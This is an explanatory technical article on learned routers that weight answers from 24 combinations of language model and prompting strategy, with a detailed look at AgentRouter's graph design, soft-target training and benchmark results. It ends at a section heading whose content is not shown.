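# Routing questions among language models and reasoning strategies with learned per-question weights

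## Questions, agents, routers and weights

A language model router is a program that decides, for each question, which of several language models should answer, or how much each of several answers should count. Routers exist because language models have different strengths, and the same model answers differently depending on how its user prompts it. A user can ask for the bare answer, ask the model to reason step by step first, or run it several times and compare the results. The combination of model and strategy that works best on one kind of question often does poorly on another. Developers train a router on past questions for which they have measured how well each combination did.

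Routing between models began largely as a way to save money. Large models do better on hard questions but cost more per question, so sending easy questions to a small model can cut costs with little loss in quality. *FrugalGPT* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, tries models in order of rising cost until one returns a satisfactory answer. *RouteLLM* (2024), by Isaac Ong and colleagues, uses human preferences between answers to train a router that chooses between a strong model and a weak one. Later routers chose among larger sets of models, and some also chose how the models would work together. *MasRouter* (2025), by Yanwei Yue and colleagues, selects a mode of collaboration, the roles within it and the models that fill them. *Select-then-Solve* (2026), by Zhou, Tan and colleagues, keeps the model fixed and routes only among ways of reasoning. *AgentRouter* (2025), by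 Zhang, Shi and colleagues, routes among pairs of a model and a way of using it, and aims for accuracy without considering cost.

### A pool of 24 agents

A *backbone* is the base language model that produces the text. A *strategy* is a way of prompting a backbone or combining several of its outputs; papers also call it a "role", "paradigm" or "agent design". An *agent* is one backbone paired with one strategy. Elsewhere in AI, the word usually means a program that carries out tasks on its own, which is more than these agents do. The *pool* is the fixed set of agents a router can choose from.

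Zhang and colleagues built their pool from four backbones, each from a different company: Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo from Alibaba, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct from Mistral AI and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI. All four belong to families of modest-sized, downloadable models released between late 2023 and August 2025. Pairing each backbone with each of six strategies gives 24 agents. *EvolveRouter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later used the same 24 agents in a system that also rewrites their prompts.

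Each question comes with one or more passages of text, and every agent must end with a short answer. Huang and colleagues include rules in every call that limit the answer to twelve words and require a best guess even when the evidence is weak. Short answers make voting practical because two agents can easily give the same few words but will almost never write the same paragraph.

### How each strategy reaches an answer

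The raw strategy calls a model once. The prompt contains the question and its passages, and the model answers.

Chain-of-thought also takes one call, with an added instruction to think step by step before answering. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The usual explanation for why it works is that the model can build on the steps it has already written. It is unclear how much reasoning the agents in the 24-agent pool write out, because Huang and colleagues wrap every call in a general instruction to output only the short answer and never explain. A model that followed this exactly would write no steps.

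Self-consistency runs chain-of-thought several times on the same question and returns the answer that most runs reach. The runs can differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. In the original method, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, each run takes one call. The number of calls is uncertain for the version in the pool. Zhang and colleagues describe the version with several runs but give neither its prompt nor the number of runs. Huang and colleagues describe it too, but their prompt asks the model to sample several candidates and hold the vote "internally", which implies a single call. That would be a weaker procedure, because the model does not draw candidates independently within one call.

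ReAct with reflection combines two older methods. In ReAct (Shunyu Yao and colleagues, 2023), a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as a web search. In Reflexion (Noah Shinn and colleagues, 2023), a model criticises its own attempt in words and tries again. The prompts for the pool keep the criticism but don't mention actions. In the first call, the model plans its steps silently and answers. In the second, it follows a judge prompt to check that answer and returns either "final" or "revise" with feedback. The agent therefore needs two calls if the verdict is "final" and at least three if it is "revise". Zhou and colleagues use the same names for much larger strategies. Their ReAct strategy has web search and a tool for running Python code, and can make up to 15 calls, while their separate reflection strategy makes between 3 and 45.

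Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2024), in which several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and revise over a number of rounds. The pool uses a shorter form with three distinct roles. Debater A proposes one answer and supports it with one or two very short quotations from the passages. Debater B looks for weak quotations or missing steps and may offer one alternative. A judge reads both and writes the final answer. The same backbone model plays all three roles under different prompts, so a debate takes three calls, which must run in sequence.

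Multi-agent summary also uses three model calls. Two solvers work on the question separately, and each returns an answer with a brief account of its reasoning. A summariser reads both and returns the shared answer if they agree, or uses its own reasoning to decide if they differ. Zhang and colleagues give the two solvers identical prompts, so any difference between them comes from the randomness of the model. They set the sampling temperature low (0.2, where 0 means always taking the most likely next word), and the solvers will probably agree often for that reason alone.

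Going by the prompts, the six strategies need at least 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 11 model calls per backbone, or 44 for the whole pool on one question. Collecting training answers for 500 questions would then take at least 22,000 calls, and more if self-consistency runs several times. Huang and colleagues give a figure of 12,000, which counts each of the 24 agents as one call per question.

### Scoring an answer

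Both teams score answers in the manner of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test from 2016. The scoring begins by normalising the agent's answer and the reference answer: it puts both in lower case and strips out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Exact match* (EM) is then 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. *F1* gives partial credit for words in common. It combines precision, the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer:

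F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One question published by Zhang and colleagues asks what caused an accident, and the reference answer is "the bus lost control on a curve". One agent answered "Lost control on curve". After normalisation, which removes articles, the reference has five words (bus, lost, control, on, curve) and the agent's answer has four, all of them in the reference. Precision is 4/4 and recall is 4/5, so F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8 = 8/9, or about 0.89. EM is 0 because the answer lacks the word "bus". Removing articles matters for answers this short, because if "the" and "a" had stayed in, recall would have been 4/7 and F1 8/11, or about 0.73.

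F1 measures word overlap rather than meaning. Against the reference "Henry J. Kaiser", the answer "Henry Kaiser" has an F1 of 0.8, which seems fair, but "Edgar Kaiser", his son's name, still scores 0.4. EM, by contrast, gives 0 to a correct answer worded slightly differently. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, which papers usually report on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Three ways to use the weights

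A *router* scores every agent in the pool for a given question and turns the scores into *weights* that add up to 1. In AgentRouter, a neural network does this using a graph of the question, its passages and the agents. With 24 agents, an equal split gives each about 0.042, so a weight of 0.08 is roughly double the equal share. A weight compares an agent with the others in the pool and is not the probability that the agent is right. If all 24 agents are equally good on a question, each should get 0.042, whether they are all right or all wrong.

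The developer of a system can use the weights to pick one agent, to keep the few agents with the highest weights, or to weight the votes of the entire pool. These can lead to different answers from the same numbers. Suppose that a pool has seven agents, that the question asks for a year, and that the agents answer as follows:

| Answer | Weights of the agents that gave it | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
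| 1912 | 0.30, 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 1915 | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1921 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.14 |

Picking one agent means taking the answer of the agent with the highest weight, here 0.30, which gives 1912. *Top-K* keeps only the K agents with the highest weights. With K = 3, the agents at 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 remain, and 1915 wins by 0.42 to 0.30. If all seven agents vote by weight, 1912 wins by 0.44 to 0.42. In an unweighted vote, 1921 would win with three of the seven votes.

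In symbols, a *weighted vote* on question q returns

ŷ(q) = the answer y with the largest sum of w_a(q) over all agents a for which y_a(q) = y

where y_a(q) is the answer of agent a and w_a(q) its weight. Picking one agent is the case in which the highest weight becomes 1 and all others 0. The condition y_a(q) = y asks for the same string, and this has an awkward side effect. "Lost control on curve" and "the bus lost control on a curve" remain different strings even after normalisation, so the agents behind them do not pool their weight, although a human reader would say that they agree.

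The three uses also need different things from the router. Picking depends only on which agent the router ranks first, so even large errors about the other 23 don't matter as long as those agents stay below it. A weighted vote also depends on the sizes of the weights, which determine how many weak agents it takes to outvote a strong one. Picking runs one agent, which usually takes one to three model calls, while a vote of the full pool runs all 24 and takes at least 44. Zhang and colleagues use the full vote by default and also test smaller values of K.

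### Best single agent, majority vote and oracle

A router is worth using only if it does better than simpler methods. The obvious comparison is with the *best single agent*, the one with the highest average score on a dataset, used for every question. This agent differs between datasets. Huang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b with debate had the highest F1, 75.2, on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, the same agent scored 42.7, and Mixtral with chain-of-thought had the highest score in the pool, 60.3.

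Both teams pick the "best agent" baseline from the table of measured scores, so it benefits from hindsight. Someone who had to commit to one agent beforehand might well choose a worse one, which would be somewhat easier for a router to beat. Both teams also choose the best agent by F1, and another agent may have a higher EM. On NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, gpt-oss-20b with debate has the highest F1, and Huang and colleagues report its EM of 37.1 as the best agent's. Qwen2.5-7B using ReAct with reflection reached an EM of 42.3 on the same questions. A router can therefore beat the "best agent" on EM and still lose to another agent in its own pool.

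The *majority vote* gives all agents equal weight and returns the most common answer, even if half or fewer of them gave it. On 2WikiMultihopQA its F1 was 67.7, well above the average agent's 52.2, presumably because right answers tend to coincide while wrong ones vary. It was also well below the best single agent's 75.2, and the make-up of the pool explains much of that gap. Every gpt-oss-20b agent scored above 71 on this dataset and no other agent reached 58, but the other three backbones supply 18 of the 24 votes. Good weights should correct this kind of imbalance.

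The *oracle*, at the other end of the scale, is an imaginary router that knows the reference answers and always picks an agent that answered correctly, if there is one. The *oracle gap* is the difference between its score and a real method's. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Huang and colleagues measured an EM of 86.0 for the oracle and 64.6 for the best single agent, a gap of 21.4 points. There is also a gap when only the strategy varies. With GPT-5 as the backbone, Zhou and colleagues measured 74.1% for the oracle and 61.8% for the best fixed strategy. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B, the figures were 55.7% and 31.7%.

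The gap overstates how much a better router could win, because the oracle's score also includes lucky guesses. If five agents answered yes-or-no questions by each tossing a coin, each would be right half the time, and no router could do better by choosing among them. But at least one of the five would be right on about 31 of every 32 questions, so the oracle would score about 97%. Real agents don't answer at random, but more of the gap is luck that no router can learn to predict when the pool has more agents or the questions allow fewer answers.

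The oracle's score is a ceiling for any method that chooses among the agents' answers. Under EM, a vote scores 1 on a question only if it returns a correct string, and since some agent gave that string, the oracle also scores 1. The vote therefore cannot beat the oracle on any single question or on average. This is true for any weights, so the ceiling also applies to picking, top-K and the plain majority vote. It applies to F1 too, provided that the oracle picks the answer with the highest F1. The ceiling is specific to one recorded set of answers, so rewriting an agent's prompt or rerunning the pool produces new answers and a new ceiling.

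A step that writes a new answer can score above the oracle, which only picks from the answers in the pool. Suppose that one agent says "Lost control on curve" and another says "the bus ran off the road". Neither matches the reference exactly, so the oracle has an EM of 0 on the question. A model that reads both could write "the bus lost control on a curve" and score 1. It could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, whereas a vote for the correct answer would keep it unchanged. Inside the pool, the debate judge and the summariser can also write new answers after reading those of the debaters and solvers, but each new answer enters the vote as one of 24, and the oracle can pick it like any other.

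*LLM-Blender* (2023), by Dongfu Jiang, Xiang Ren and Bill Yuchen Lin, ranks the answers of separate models and then has another model fuse the best ones into a new text. In their comparison, Huang and colleagues instead had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, select one of the pool's existing answers. That version is again subject to the ceiling, since it can't be right when every answer in the pool is wrong.

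## AgentRouter: how a question becomes 24 weights

AgentRouter can set its weights before any agent has answered. Software turns the question, the passages and the agents into a graph, which a neural network uses to score every agent.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the graph with the question "Who is known as 'the Falcon'?" The passage describes *The Falcon Takes Over*, a 1942 mystery film in which George Sanders plays Gay Lawrence, a detective nicknamed the Falcon. The reference answer is "Gay Lawrence", but an agent could easily name the actor instead.

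### The nodes

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In AgentRouter's graph, one node represents the question and 24 represent the agents. The rest are entity nodes, which the open-source text analysis library spaCy creates from the names, dates and numbers in the passages. The Falcon passage produces 12 entity nodes, including "George Sanders", "Gay Lawrence", "the Falcon" and "1942". Each entity node holds the entity's wording, its type (such as person or date) and how often it occurs, so that repeated names can have more influence.

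Every node starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that an encoder computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The question node uses the text of the question. An entity node uses the entity's name, type and frequency, and an agent node uses a description of the agent's strategy and prompt. An agent's embedding doesn't include its past performance, so the router can learn this only through training. Because the prompts are the same for all four backbones, the initial embeddings of debate with Llama and debate with Mixtral differ only if their descriptions name the backbone.

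AgentRouter extracts relations between entities with spaCy's dependency parser, which works out the grammar of each sentence. The resulting triples include (The Falcon Takes Over, star, George Sanders) and (George Sanders, as, Gay Lawrence). If every relation were its own type of edge, with its own learned parameters, most types would occur too rarely for the network to learn from them, because almost any verb can be a relation. Sorting verbs into a few broad classes would lose much of their meaning.

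Zhang and colleagues instead turn each relation into a node. The film has an edge to a node labelled "star", which has an edge to George Sanders. The graph then needs only two types of edge for all relations, one into a relation node and one out of it, and the relation node's embedding encodes the verb.

### The edges

The graph has four kinds of edge. For two of the datasets, Zhang and colleagues report how many of each kind an average question produces, except for the question–agent edges, whose number follows from the size of the pool:

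| Edge | What it records | HotpotQA | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question–entity | The question mentions the entity | 23.0 | 3.8 |
| Entity–entity | The parser found a relation | 331.6 | 110.3 |
| Agent–entity | The entity is relevant to the agent | 74.6 | 89.2 |
| Question–agent | How much the agent should count | 24 | 24 |

HotpotQA questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia paragraphs, and their graphs are larger, averaging 111.6 entity nodes against 46.0 for NewsQA. These counts probably leave out the relation nodes. Even if each relation accounts for two of the 331.6 entity–entity edges on HotpotQA, there would be about 166 relations, which is more than the number of entity nodes. The graphs the network processes are therefore likely more than twice as large as the counts suggest.

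Zhang and colleagues call the question–agent edges "trainable". Training adjusts a network, shared by all questions, that computes the weight of an edge from the nodes at its two ends. Every question produces a new graph, so a weight learned for one question's edge would be useless for the next question. In their formal statement of the problem, they also write that these edges hold the agents' responses or performance. Performance is available only in training, because measuring it requires a reference answer.

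*GraphRouter* (2025), by Tao Feng, Yanzhen Shen and Jiaxuan You, used a graph for routing before AgentRouter did. It links questions to candidate models and predicts which link is best. It represents each question and its context as a single node, whereas AgentRouter splits the context into entities and relations. Zhang and colleagues argue that the added detail helps the router, but they did not test AgentRouter without the entities, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

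### Two accounts of the agent–entity edges

The agent–entity edges are meant to show which parts of the passages each agent concentrates on. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of making them. In the main text, they prompt each agent to name the entities it finds most relevant. In an appendix, a language model judge receives the question, the nearby part of the graph and a description of the agent, and scores each agent–entity pair. The highest-scoring pairs become edges, which mark the agent as "responsible" for the entity. In the Falcon example, the judge links the agent that pairs Llama-3-8B with multi-agent summary to entities including the film and George Sanders.

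These procedures would put different information into the graph. If the agents name their own entities, the edges contain some evidence of how each agent reads the passage, and an agent that overlooks Gay Lawrence may answer wrongly. A judge that works from a description can only predict how each agent will read the passage.

The version published at ACL in July 2026 keeps both accounts. Only the code behind the experiments could settle which one Zhang and colleagues used, and they link an anonymised repository for it. Huang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, repeat the main-text account for EvolveRouter but write in their appendix that the edges record what each *backbone* finds relevant. If that is literally true, the six agents that share a backbone have identical edges, and this part of the graph cannot help the router choose between strategies.

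The network can also run on a ready-made graph. *NG-Router* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to questions about whether a food suits a person's health, using a benchmark that supplies a graph of foods, health conditions and nutrients with each question. The router's F1 was 0.3, 2.8 and 3.5 points above the best single strategy on the benchmark's three sets of questions. *NG-Router* then kept only the entities to which the training loss responded most strongly. On the set with the smallest gain, this removed about 70% of the nodes and raised F1 from 49.7 to 75.3. The agents take their evidence from the graph, so much of the increase probably came from giving them less irrelevant material rather than from better routing.

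### Passing messages through the graph

The network is a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly updates its embedding using the embeddings of its neighbours. AgentRouter's is *heterogeneous*, meaning it treats different types of node and edge differently. It first converts all embeddings to a common form, using a different learned conversion (a projection) for each type of node.

In each layer, a node u sends a message to every node v to which it has an edge. If the edge is of type ψ, the message is

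m_ψ(u→v) = Proj(W_ψ · h_u)

where h_u is the current embedding of u and W_ψ is a matrix of learned numbers that all edges of that type share. Node v averages the messages it receives along each type of edge, which gives one average m̄_ψ per type. It then computes its new embedding:

new h_v = U_τ( h_v ‖ Σ_ψ w_ψ · m̄_ψ )

The symbol ‖ joins two lists end to end, so the update function U_τ receives both the old embedding of v and the combined messages. Each node type τ has its own U_τ. The number w_ψ is a *gate* that controls how strongly messages along one type of edge count.

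The George Sanders node can receive messages from the relation node "star", from any agent with an edge to it and, if the question mentions him, from the question. Averaging within each group of neighbours prevents a large group from outweighing a small one. If nine agents and one relation node send messages, the agents' average and the relation's message have equal weight in the sum before the gates apply. Each layer has one gate per edge type and uses it for all questions, so training can make agent–entity edges count more than entity–entity edges in general, but the gates can't do this for one question only.

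Huang and colleagues give the same formulas for EvolveRouter, but they list a different layer, HGTConv, in their settings. This layer comes from the Heterogeneous Graph Transformer, which gives each neighbour a learned attention weight instead of taking a plain average. If they used it unmodified, the router can give some entities more weight than others, which the printed formulas don't allow.

Zhang and colleagues use two layers, which limits how far information can travel, because a message crosses one edge per layer. They explain the Falcon example with a chain from the film to George Sanders, then to Gay Lawrence, then to "the Falcon". Each of the three relations is itself a node, so the chain is six edges long. The question node has an edge to "the Falcon", so after two layers it can contain information about "the Falcon" and the relation nodes next to it, but not about Gay Lawrence,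 who is one step further away. A two-layer network of this design therefore can't follow the chain, though the chain may describe how a reader would find the answer. In their tests, adding layers did not reliably help and sometimes lowered F1, especially on questions that combine several facts.

This need not be a fault. The router has to predict which agents will find the answer, not find it itself, and the general character of a question may be enough for that. The agents work from the text, and their published prompts mention the question, the context and retrieved documents, but not the graph.

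The question node also carries hints about the type of question. A keyword scan maps words such as "who", "where" and "why" to broad categories (person, location, reason), which the network uses when it scores the agents. Zhang and colleagues also add question-type labels where a dataset provides them, as 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA do. Users' questions don't come with these labels, so a router that relies on them in testing may do somewhat worse in practice.

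### From scores to weights

After the last layer, the router joins the question's embedding to an agent's embedding and passes the result through a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which returns a single number, the score:

s(q, a) = MLP( h_q ‖ h_a )

It does this for all 24 agents and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function:

w_a(q) = exp(s(q, a)) / Σ_b exp(s(q, b))

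The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum over all agents b makes the weights add up to 1. The ratio of two agents' weights depends only on the difference between their scores. An agent that scores 1 point above another gets e ≈ 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores 4 points above gets about 55 times its weight. No weight is ever exactly 0, so even the lowest-ranked agent contributes to a full vote.

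### The soft target

To train the router, Zhang and colleagues run all 24 agents on each training question and measure the F1 of each answer. They then convert the F1 scores into a distribution over the agents, the *soft target*, which the router learns to reproduce. The formula is another softmax:

p*_a(q) = exp(F1_a(q) / τ) / Σ_b exp(F1_b(q) / τ)

Here F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and τ is the *softmax temperature*, which both teams set to 0.25. A fully correct answer therefore contributes e^(1/0.25) = e^4 ≈ 54.6 to the sum, and an answer with no correct words contributes e^0 = 1.

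If 12 agents are right and 12 are wrong, the sum is 12 × 54.6 + 12 × 1 ≈ 667. Each right agent gets 54.6/667 ≈ 0.082, and each wrong agent gets 1/667 ≈ 0.0015. If only one agent is right, the sum is 54.6 + 23 = 77.6, and that agent gets 54.6/77.6 ≈ 0.70. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Right agents (of 24) | Target for each right agent | Target for each wrong agent | All right agents together |
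|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.042 | – |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.013 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.0054 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.082 | 0.0015 | 0.98 |
| 23 | 0.043 | 0.0008 | 0.999 |
| 24 | 0.042 | – | 1 |

A right agent's share is always 54.6 times a wrong agent's, but its size depends on how many other agents were also right. An agent gets more than eight times as large a share when it alone is right as when 11 others are also right. The router can't learn which agents are better from a question that they all get right or all get wrong. Such a question only pulls the weights for similar questions towards equality.

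The softmax temperature controls how much more weight a right agent gets than a wrong one. At 0.5, a right agent would get only e^2 ≈ 7.4 times as much, and a lone right agent would get a weight of 0.24. At 0.1, a lone right agent would get about 0.999. At AgentRouter's value of 0.25, a lone right agent outweighs the other 23 combined, as it would at any temperature below about 0.32. Zhang and colleagues report no tests of other values. The only temperature they describe varying is the sampling temperature of the language models.

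Partial credit also enters the target. Suppose that ten agents answer the Falcon question with "Gay Lawrence", four with "Lawrence" and ten with "George Sanders". "Lawrence" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3, and it contributes e^(2.67) ≈ 14.4 to the sum. The sum over all agents is about 614, and the targets are as follows:

| Answer | F1 | Target per agent | Number of agents | Total |
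|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay Lawrence | 1 | 0.089 | 10 | 0.89 |
| Lawrence | 0.67 | 0.023 | 4 | 0.09 |
| George Sanders | 0 | 0.0016 | 10 | 0.02 |

Most readers would accept "Lawrence" as correct, but an agent that gives this answer gets about a quarter of what it would have got for the full name. Word overlap can also benefit a wrong answer. "Edgar Kaiser" has an F1 of 0.4 against "Henry J. Kaiser", so it would get about five times as much as a wrong name with no word in common. An agent that returns nothing has an F1 of 0, the same as an agent that confidently gives a wrong answer with no matching words, so the router can't learn to tell the two apart.

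Zhang and colleagues also apply label smoothing of 0.001, which usually means mixing a very small equal share into the target. This would change each target in the cases above by less than 0.001.

### Does the loss matter, or the target?

During training, a *loss* measures how far the router's weights are from the soft target, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce it. AgentRouter uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

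L(q) = Σ_a p*_a · log( p*_a / w_a )

It is 0 when the weights equal the target and positive otherwise. Zhang and colleagues prefer it to cross-entropy, another common loss, because in their view cross-entropy mainly emphasises the best agent while KL divergence matches the whole distribution. Shi and colleagues give the same reason. It doesn't hold if both losses use the same soft target. The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the KL divergence splits into two sums:

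L(q) = Σ_a p*_a · log p*_a − Σ_a p*_a · log w_a

The second sum, including its minus sign, is the cross-entropy between the target and the weights. The first contains only the target, which stays fixed while the router trains. Training follows the gradient, which shows how the loss changes when a score changes, and a fixed quantity has no effect on it. For both losses, the gradient with respect to an agent's score is

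w_a − p*_a

Training raises an agent's score when its weight is below its target and lowers the score when its weight is above. For example, if an untrained router gives every agent 0.042 on a question that 12 agents got right, the gradient is 0.042 − 0.082 = −0.040 for each right agent and 0.042 − 0.0015 = +0.040 for each wrong one. The KL divergence is 0.60 and the cross-entropy is 3.18, but training on either would change the network in the same way. The only practical difference is that KL divergence is easier to read as a measure of progress, because its minimum is always 0, while the minimum of the cross-entropy depends on the question (here it is 2.58).

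The benefit Zhang and colleagues describe comes from the soft target. Cross-entropy is often used with a "hard" target, which gives 1 to a single best agent and 0 to all others. If 12 agents are equally right, the 1 goes to one of them arbitrarily, and the router learns to lower the weights of the other 11 as if they were wrong. A soft target avoids this with either cross-entropy or KL divergence. Huang and colleagues justify the KL divergence more carefully, by saying that the target is a distribution over agents rather than a single best agent.

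Zhang and colleagues correctly say that another alternative, the mean squared error, gives very weak corrections for agents with low weights. Its gradient includes the agent's own weight as a factor, so the correction almost vanishes if the weight is close to 0. Suppose the only right agent has a weight of 0.001 and the other 23 share the rest equally. The KL gradient for the right agent's score is 0.001 − 0.70 ≈ −0.70. Summing the squared errors over the agents would give a gradient of about −0.0015, almost 500 times smaller, so the router would recover from its mistake much more slowly.

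If the router can't tell a group of questions apart, it has to give them all the same weights, and the total gradient over the group is zero when each agent's weight equals the average of its targets. Suppose only agent A is right on half of the group and only agent B on the other half. A's target is 0.70 on the first half and 0.013 on the second, so the router should settle at a weight of about 0.36 for A, and the same for B. Real weights should therefore be flatter than the targets for single questions, and the highest weight in the examples that Zhang and colleagues publish is only 0.125.

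### The training set-up

Zhang and colleagues train a separate router for each dataset. They train on the first 500 questions of the official training set, use the first 100 of the official validation set to decide when to stop training, and test on the next 100. Taking questions by position makes the selection easy to repeat, but it can reduce variety. NewsQA has around 12 questions per news article, so if its file groups questions by article, 500 training questions cover only about 40 articles.

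The embeddings inside the network (its "hidden size") have 256 numbers each. Zhang and colleagues found that larger sizes helped more consistently than extra layers. They train with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001 and keep the version of the router with the best F1 on the 100 validation questions. That choice depends on the answers that come out of the vote, whereas the training loss compares weights with targets.

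Huang and colleagues train their version of the router for up to 20 passes over the data, stopping early after five passes without improvement. Their loss has two extra terms based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, one for backbones and one for agents. Another output predicts the type of the question. Zhang and colleagues list none of these details except the use of question types, so the two routers may differ slightly even though the main formulas are the same.

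### The vote and what it costs

For a new question, the trained router computes 24 weights from the graph, and the system uses them to combine the answers. Zhang and colleagues also allow for reranking the answers or learning to merge them, but they use the weighted vote in their experiments. With a smaller K, the system sorts agents by weight and breaks ties by position in the list, so that repeated runs select the same agents.

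If the router had learned the target from the Falcon example exactly, "Gay Lawrence" would win with a total of 0.89. The four votes for "Lawrence" would not add to this total because the strings differ. "Gay Lawrence" would not need them to win here, but they could matter with a real router, whose weights are flatter.

The 24 answers take at least 44 model calls, or 60 if self-consistency runs five times per backbone. Building the agent–entity edges adds more. If each agent names its own entities, that takes another 24 calls, for a total of at least 68 per question. A judge that runs once per agent would also need at least 24 calls. A judge that scores each agent–entity pair in a separate call would need about 2,700 on an average HotpotQA question, which seems unlikely. If the edges come from the four backbones, four calls would be enough, for a total of at least 48.

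These extra calls matter most when the router is meant to save work. Keeping only the three agents with the highest weights reduces the calls for answers from 44 to between 3 and about 9, but the router needs the complete graph before it can rank the agents. If the edges take 24 calls, building the graph would take more calls than answering. Huang and colleagues report that EvolveRouter consults an average of 2.9 to 7.4 agents per question for answers, but that figure doesn't include the calls that build the graph.

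The full vote has a speed advantage because its agents can start answering while the system builds the graph, whereas a top-K system has to finish the graph and compute the weights before the first agent starts. With enough parallel capacity, the user of a full vote waits mainly for the longest sequence of calls, which is three calls for a debate and may be longer for an agent that revises its answer.

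Preparing to train the router takes many model calls. Answering the training questions takes 22,000 calls, answering the 100 validation questions takes 4,400, and building the edges for all 600 questions takes another 14,400, at 24 calls per graph. The total is at least 40,800 calls for each dataset. Zhang and colleagues store the answers, so they can retrain the router without generating them again. Training the network itself takes little compute, and they did it on one NVIDIA RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. Huang and colleagues report a time of under five minutes, but they describe it in one place as the time for the whole training and in another as the time for each pass over the data. Even if it is the time for each pass, 20 passes would take less than 100 minutes. Adding a 25th agent would mean running it on all 600 questions, recomputing every target and training again.

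Zhang and colleagues list their neglect of cost as a limitation and say they deliberately favoured accuracy. The soft target depends only on F1, so if the raw agent and the debate agent of the same backbone both answer correctly, they get the same target, although the debate took three calls and the raw agent one. To account for cost, a developer could subtract a small penalty per call from F1 before applying the softmax. With a penalty of 0.05, the raw agent would get about 1.5 times the target of the debate agent when both are right, and a correct debate answer would still get a much larger target than a wrong raw answer.

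## AgentRouter: what the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentRouter on four question sets. Two, 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki) and HotpotQA, contain multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one passage. The other two, NewsQA and TriviaQA, ask more directly for a fact in the text. TriviaQA's question writers did not see the accompanying passages, so the questions and passages often use different words.

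The team tested each dataset's router on 100 questions, so each correct answer adds one point of EM. They ran everything three times and report the mean and standard deviation.

### Results on the four datasets

AgentRouter's competitors include the plain majority vote, the best single agent and a "best LLM", whose scores match those of the best agent that uses the raw strategy. There are also three published methods: GraphRouter, LLM-Blender (again in the version that only selects one of the 24 answers) and HybridLLM, which relies on a cheap heuristic where it can and asks a larger model about the remaining questions. Each cell gives F1, then EM:

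| Method | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent | 51.2 / 41.9 | 59.5 / 46.6 | 58.0 / 36.1 | 45.1 / 36.6 |
| Majority vote | 70.1 / 61.0 | 63.3 / 52.8 | 59.1 / 39.3 | 50.2 / 39.0 |
| Best LLM | 71.3 / 62.2 | 68.3 / 50.8 | 60.4 / 40.8 | 48.2 / 39.1 |
| Best single agent | 74.9 / 63.8 | 68.7 / 56.2 | 62.9 / 37.1 | 59.3 / 49.2 |
| LLM-Blender | 66.6 / 52.0 | 65.0 / 50.3 | 58.8 / 38.0 | 48.1 / 34.0 |
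| HybridLLM | 69.0 / 56.0 | 59.1 / 39.3 | 52.0 / 28.0 | 52.1 / 38.7 |
| GraphRouter | 64.1 / 56.3 | 61.7 / 49.7 | 65.0 / 50.7 | 52.4 / 42.3 |
| AgentRouter, all 24 agents | 74.9 / 67.3 | 70.5 / 57.3 | 65.6 / 48.7 | 63.4 / 51.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 87.0 | 90.7 / 83.7 | 81.4 / 61.3 | 71.8 / 60.3 |

AgentRouter's weighted vote beats the unweighted majority vote on every dataset, by 4.7 to 13.2 points of F1. Its lead over the best single agent is much smaller, at 1.9 points on HotpotQA, 2.7 on NewsQA and 4.0 on TriviaQA. On 2Wiki it has no lead, with an F1 of 74.86 against the agent's 74.89.

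The router's gains over the best single agent are smallest on the two multi-hop datasets. Zhang and colleagues write that the gains are largest on multi-hop questions. That is true on 2Wiki if the router is compared with the average agent, which it beats by 23.6 points.

The NewsQA baseline is also uncertain. The main results give the best agent an F1 of 62.89, but the highest F1 in the table of individual scores is 61.78, for gpt-oss-20b with debate. The 62.89 is probably a misprint for 59.89, the F1 of the raw gpt-oss-20b agent, which has the same standard deviation (2.62) and the same EM as the "best agent". Measured against 61.78, the router's lead would be 3.8 points.

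On NewsQA, GraphRouter has a higher EM than AgentRouter (50.7 against 48.7) but a slightly lower F1. Both EMs are far above 42.1, the highest of any single agent in the pool. This gain over single agents is the most impressive EM result in the table, but it may not be stable, because when Huang and colleagues later re-ran AgentRouter, its EM on NewsQA was only 41.3.

The three published competitors are fairly weak. On 2Wiki, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, they all score below the best single agent used for every question, and HybridLLM scores below the average agent on NewsQA. The table contains no simple trained baseline, such as a small classifier that sees only the question. In the same re-run, one such baseline came within half a point of AgentRouter's F1 on HotpotQA.

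All methods score well below the oracle. On HotpotQA, the best single agent is 22.0 F1 points below it, and AgentRouter closes 1.9 points (8%) of that gap. On TriviaQA, it closes 32% of a smaller gap. Part of the gap is due to luck, which no router could predict, so these percentages understate how much of the predictable gap AgentRouter closes.

### Does the spread come from the model or the strategy?

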